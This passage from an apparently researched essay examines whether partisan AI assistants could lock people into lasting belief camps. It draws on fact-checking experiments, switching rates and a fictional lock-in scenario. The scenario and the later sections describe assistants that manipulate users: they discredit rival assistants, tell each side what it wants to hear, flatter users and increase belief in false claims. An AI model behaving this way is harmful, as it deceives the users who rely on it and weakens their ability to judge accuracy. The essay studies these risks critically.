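| Wrongly called a false headline true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The political distance between a person and a bot did not affect how well the bot corrected false headlines. But people accepted true headlines that favoured the other party slightly less readily from a bot they saw as politically distant than from one they saw as closer to the middle.

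In O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations, camps became permanent only if agents whose beliefs were far enough apart stopped influencing each other completely. Influence hardly weakened with distance between these people and these bots. But the bots were unusually easy to trust. He, Horne and Nevo told both bots to cite professional fact-checking sites where possible, and both gave the right verdict on at least 80% of headlines of each kind. A partisan assistant built to win arguments might not have to cite such sites, and people who use one for years might come to distrust rival assistants more than these participants did after twenty minutes.

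### The argument for lock-in

Gooen (2025), in *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, imagines how a division between people with different assistants could become permanent. Gooen labels the piece speculative fiction and assumes that developers have largely succeeded in making AI do what they intend. The story begins in 2028 and can be set out as an argument:

1. People choose reasoning assistants that suit their outlook. Supporters of Donald Trump use one, the far left another and people in the middle a third. A fourth is the most accurate, but it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to.
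2. Tests show which assistant is the most accurate, but few people notice or care. One of its rivals becomes very good at making its own users distrust it.
3. People let their assistants bet for them against the others. The accurate one wins at first. Then all of them come to agree on precise, near-term facts, so it loses its advantage there.
4. On everything else, the losing assistants develop worldviews in which the bets don't count, or which are very hard to test.
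5. The assistants compete for people who haven't yet committed themselves, because those people are the cheapest to win over.
6. Eventually most people, especially those with significant resources, stay with one assistant for good. They rely on it more and more, and hand over their resources for it to manage.

Each assistant then keeps its users' beliefs from changing, and the users keep supplying it with resources, so the division reinforces itself. This need not lead to conflict. In Gooen's story, the assistants trade with one another on behalf of their users, so the disagreement lasts but resources are divided peacefully. It would become an intractable conflict only if the assistants also failed to strike bargains.

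Several steps have some support. People choose by political taste when they can, and the partisan gap in requests to Grok and Perplexity resembles the start of step 1. Steps 3 and 4 follow from the limits of betting as a way to settle disputes. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* describes a scenario in which people depend completely on AI experts in fields that have become too difficult for them to follow. Someone in that position would struggle to tell that another adviser was better, which makes the last step more plausible.

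### Would people stop changing advisers?

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people will stay with one assistant permanently. Suppose 10% of an assistant's users leave each year and don't come back. After 30 years, the period in which Gooen thinks a great deal of lock-in might happen, only about 4% of the original users would remain. If 1% leave each year, about 74% would remain. Lock-in therefore requires switching rates to stay very low for decades while the assistants keep changing.

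People show little sign of such loyalty so far. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that many people on X try Grok but few use it intensively. In the experiment by He, Horne and Nevo, more than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning bot although a right-leaning one was available. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the more sycophantic version of a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less keen to use it again. People who used AI at least weekly also moved further from their initial leaning than other participants did. If these results hold over longer periods, a company can't keep its users simply by making its chatbot agree with them more.

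None of these studies followed the same people long enough to see whether they changed assistants. Switching could become rarer if assistants remember years of a person's work and preferences, because they would be harder to replace. Companies could also keep users without flattery by making rivals seem dishonest, as in Gooen's second step, but none of these experiments included an assistant that tried to discredit another. Even when people switch, the camps may not mix, because a person who leaves one conservative assistant can move to another.

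A user can also stay with the same assistant without keeping the same beliefs. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* notes that an assistant's political alignment can change between versions without notice, and a user who trusted it completely could change opinion along with it. Full lock-in therefore requires both the developer and the user to hold a position for decades. A developer could have commercial reasons to do so, but Grok's answers suggest that keeping a model away from widely accepted information takes continual effort.

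Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a safeguard: tools that would show any source's record of accuracy within a few clicks and let anyone compare AI systems on qualities such as honesty. In Gooen's story, such comparisons already exist and most people ignore them. They might still matter to hospitals, insurers and other organisations that lose money when their advisers are wrong, and these organisations control many of the resources the story is about.

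### Persuasion in both directions

Assistants could weaken camps as well as preserve them, because conversation with an AI can change firmly held beliefs. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* summarizes earlier findings that a short dialogue with a language model can lastingly reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and that models have shifted voters' preferences and beaten people in debates. People also tend to see AI as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them, which makes them more open to opposing views, and they may consider arguments from an AI that they would dismiss from a partisan.

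However, the same ability works for false claims. He, Horne and Nevo cite a preliminary study by Costello and colleagues (2026), which found models as effective at increasing belief in conspiracy theories as at reducing it. In their own experiments, a bot that wrongly called a true headline false lowered trust in the headline about as much as a correct verdict raised it. Wrongly calling a false headline true had a weaker effect, so people did resist some errors. Persuasive AI therefore moves people towards the truth only as far as its answers are accurate, and users who ask it to check a claim often can't judge that accuracy themselves.

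Whether people stay divided also depends on who talks to whom. If one accurate assistant persuades people on both sides, their beliefs should converge. If each side has an equally persuasive assistant that defends its own position, each assistant will mostly talk to people who already agree with it, and the two sides could stay apart or move further apart. Even a shared assistant can keep the sides apart if it tells each side what that side prefers to hear. The bots in the fact-checking experiments reached people on the other side because the researchers made people use them. When people could choose, only about one liberal in nine picked the right-leaning bot.
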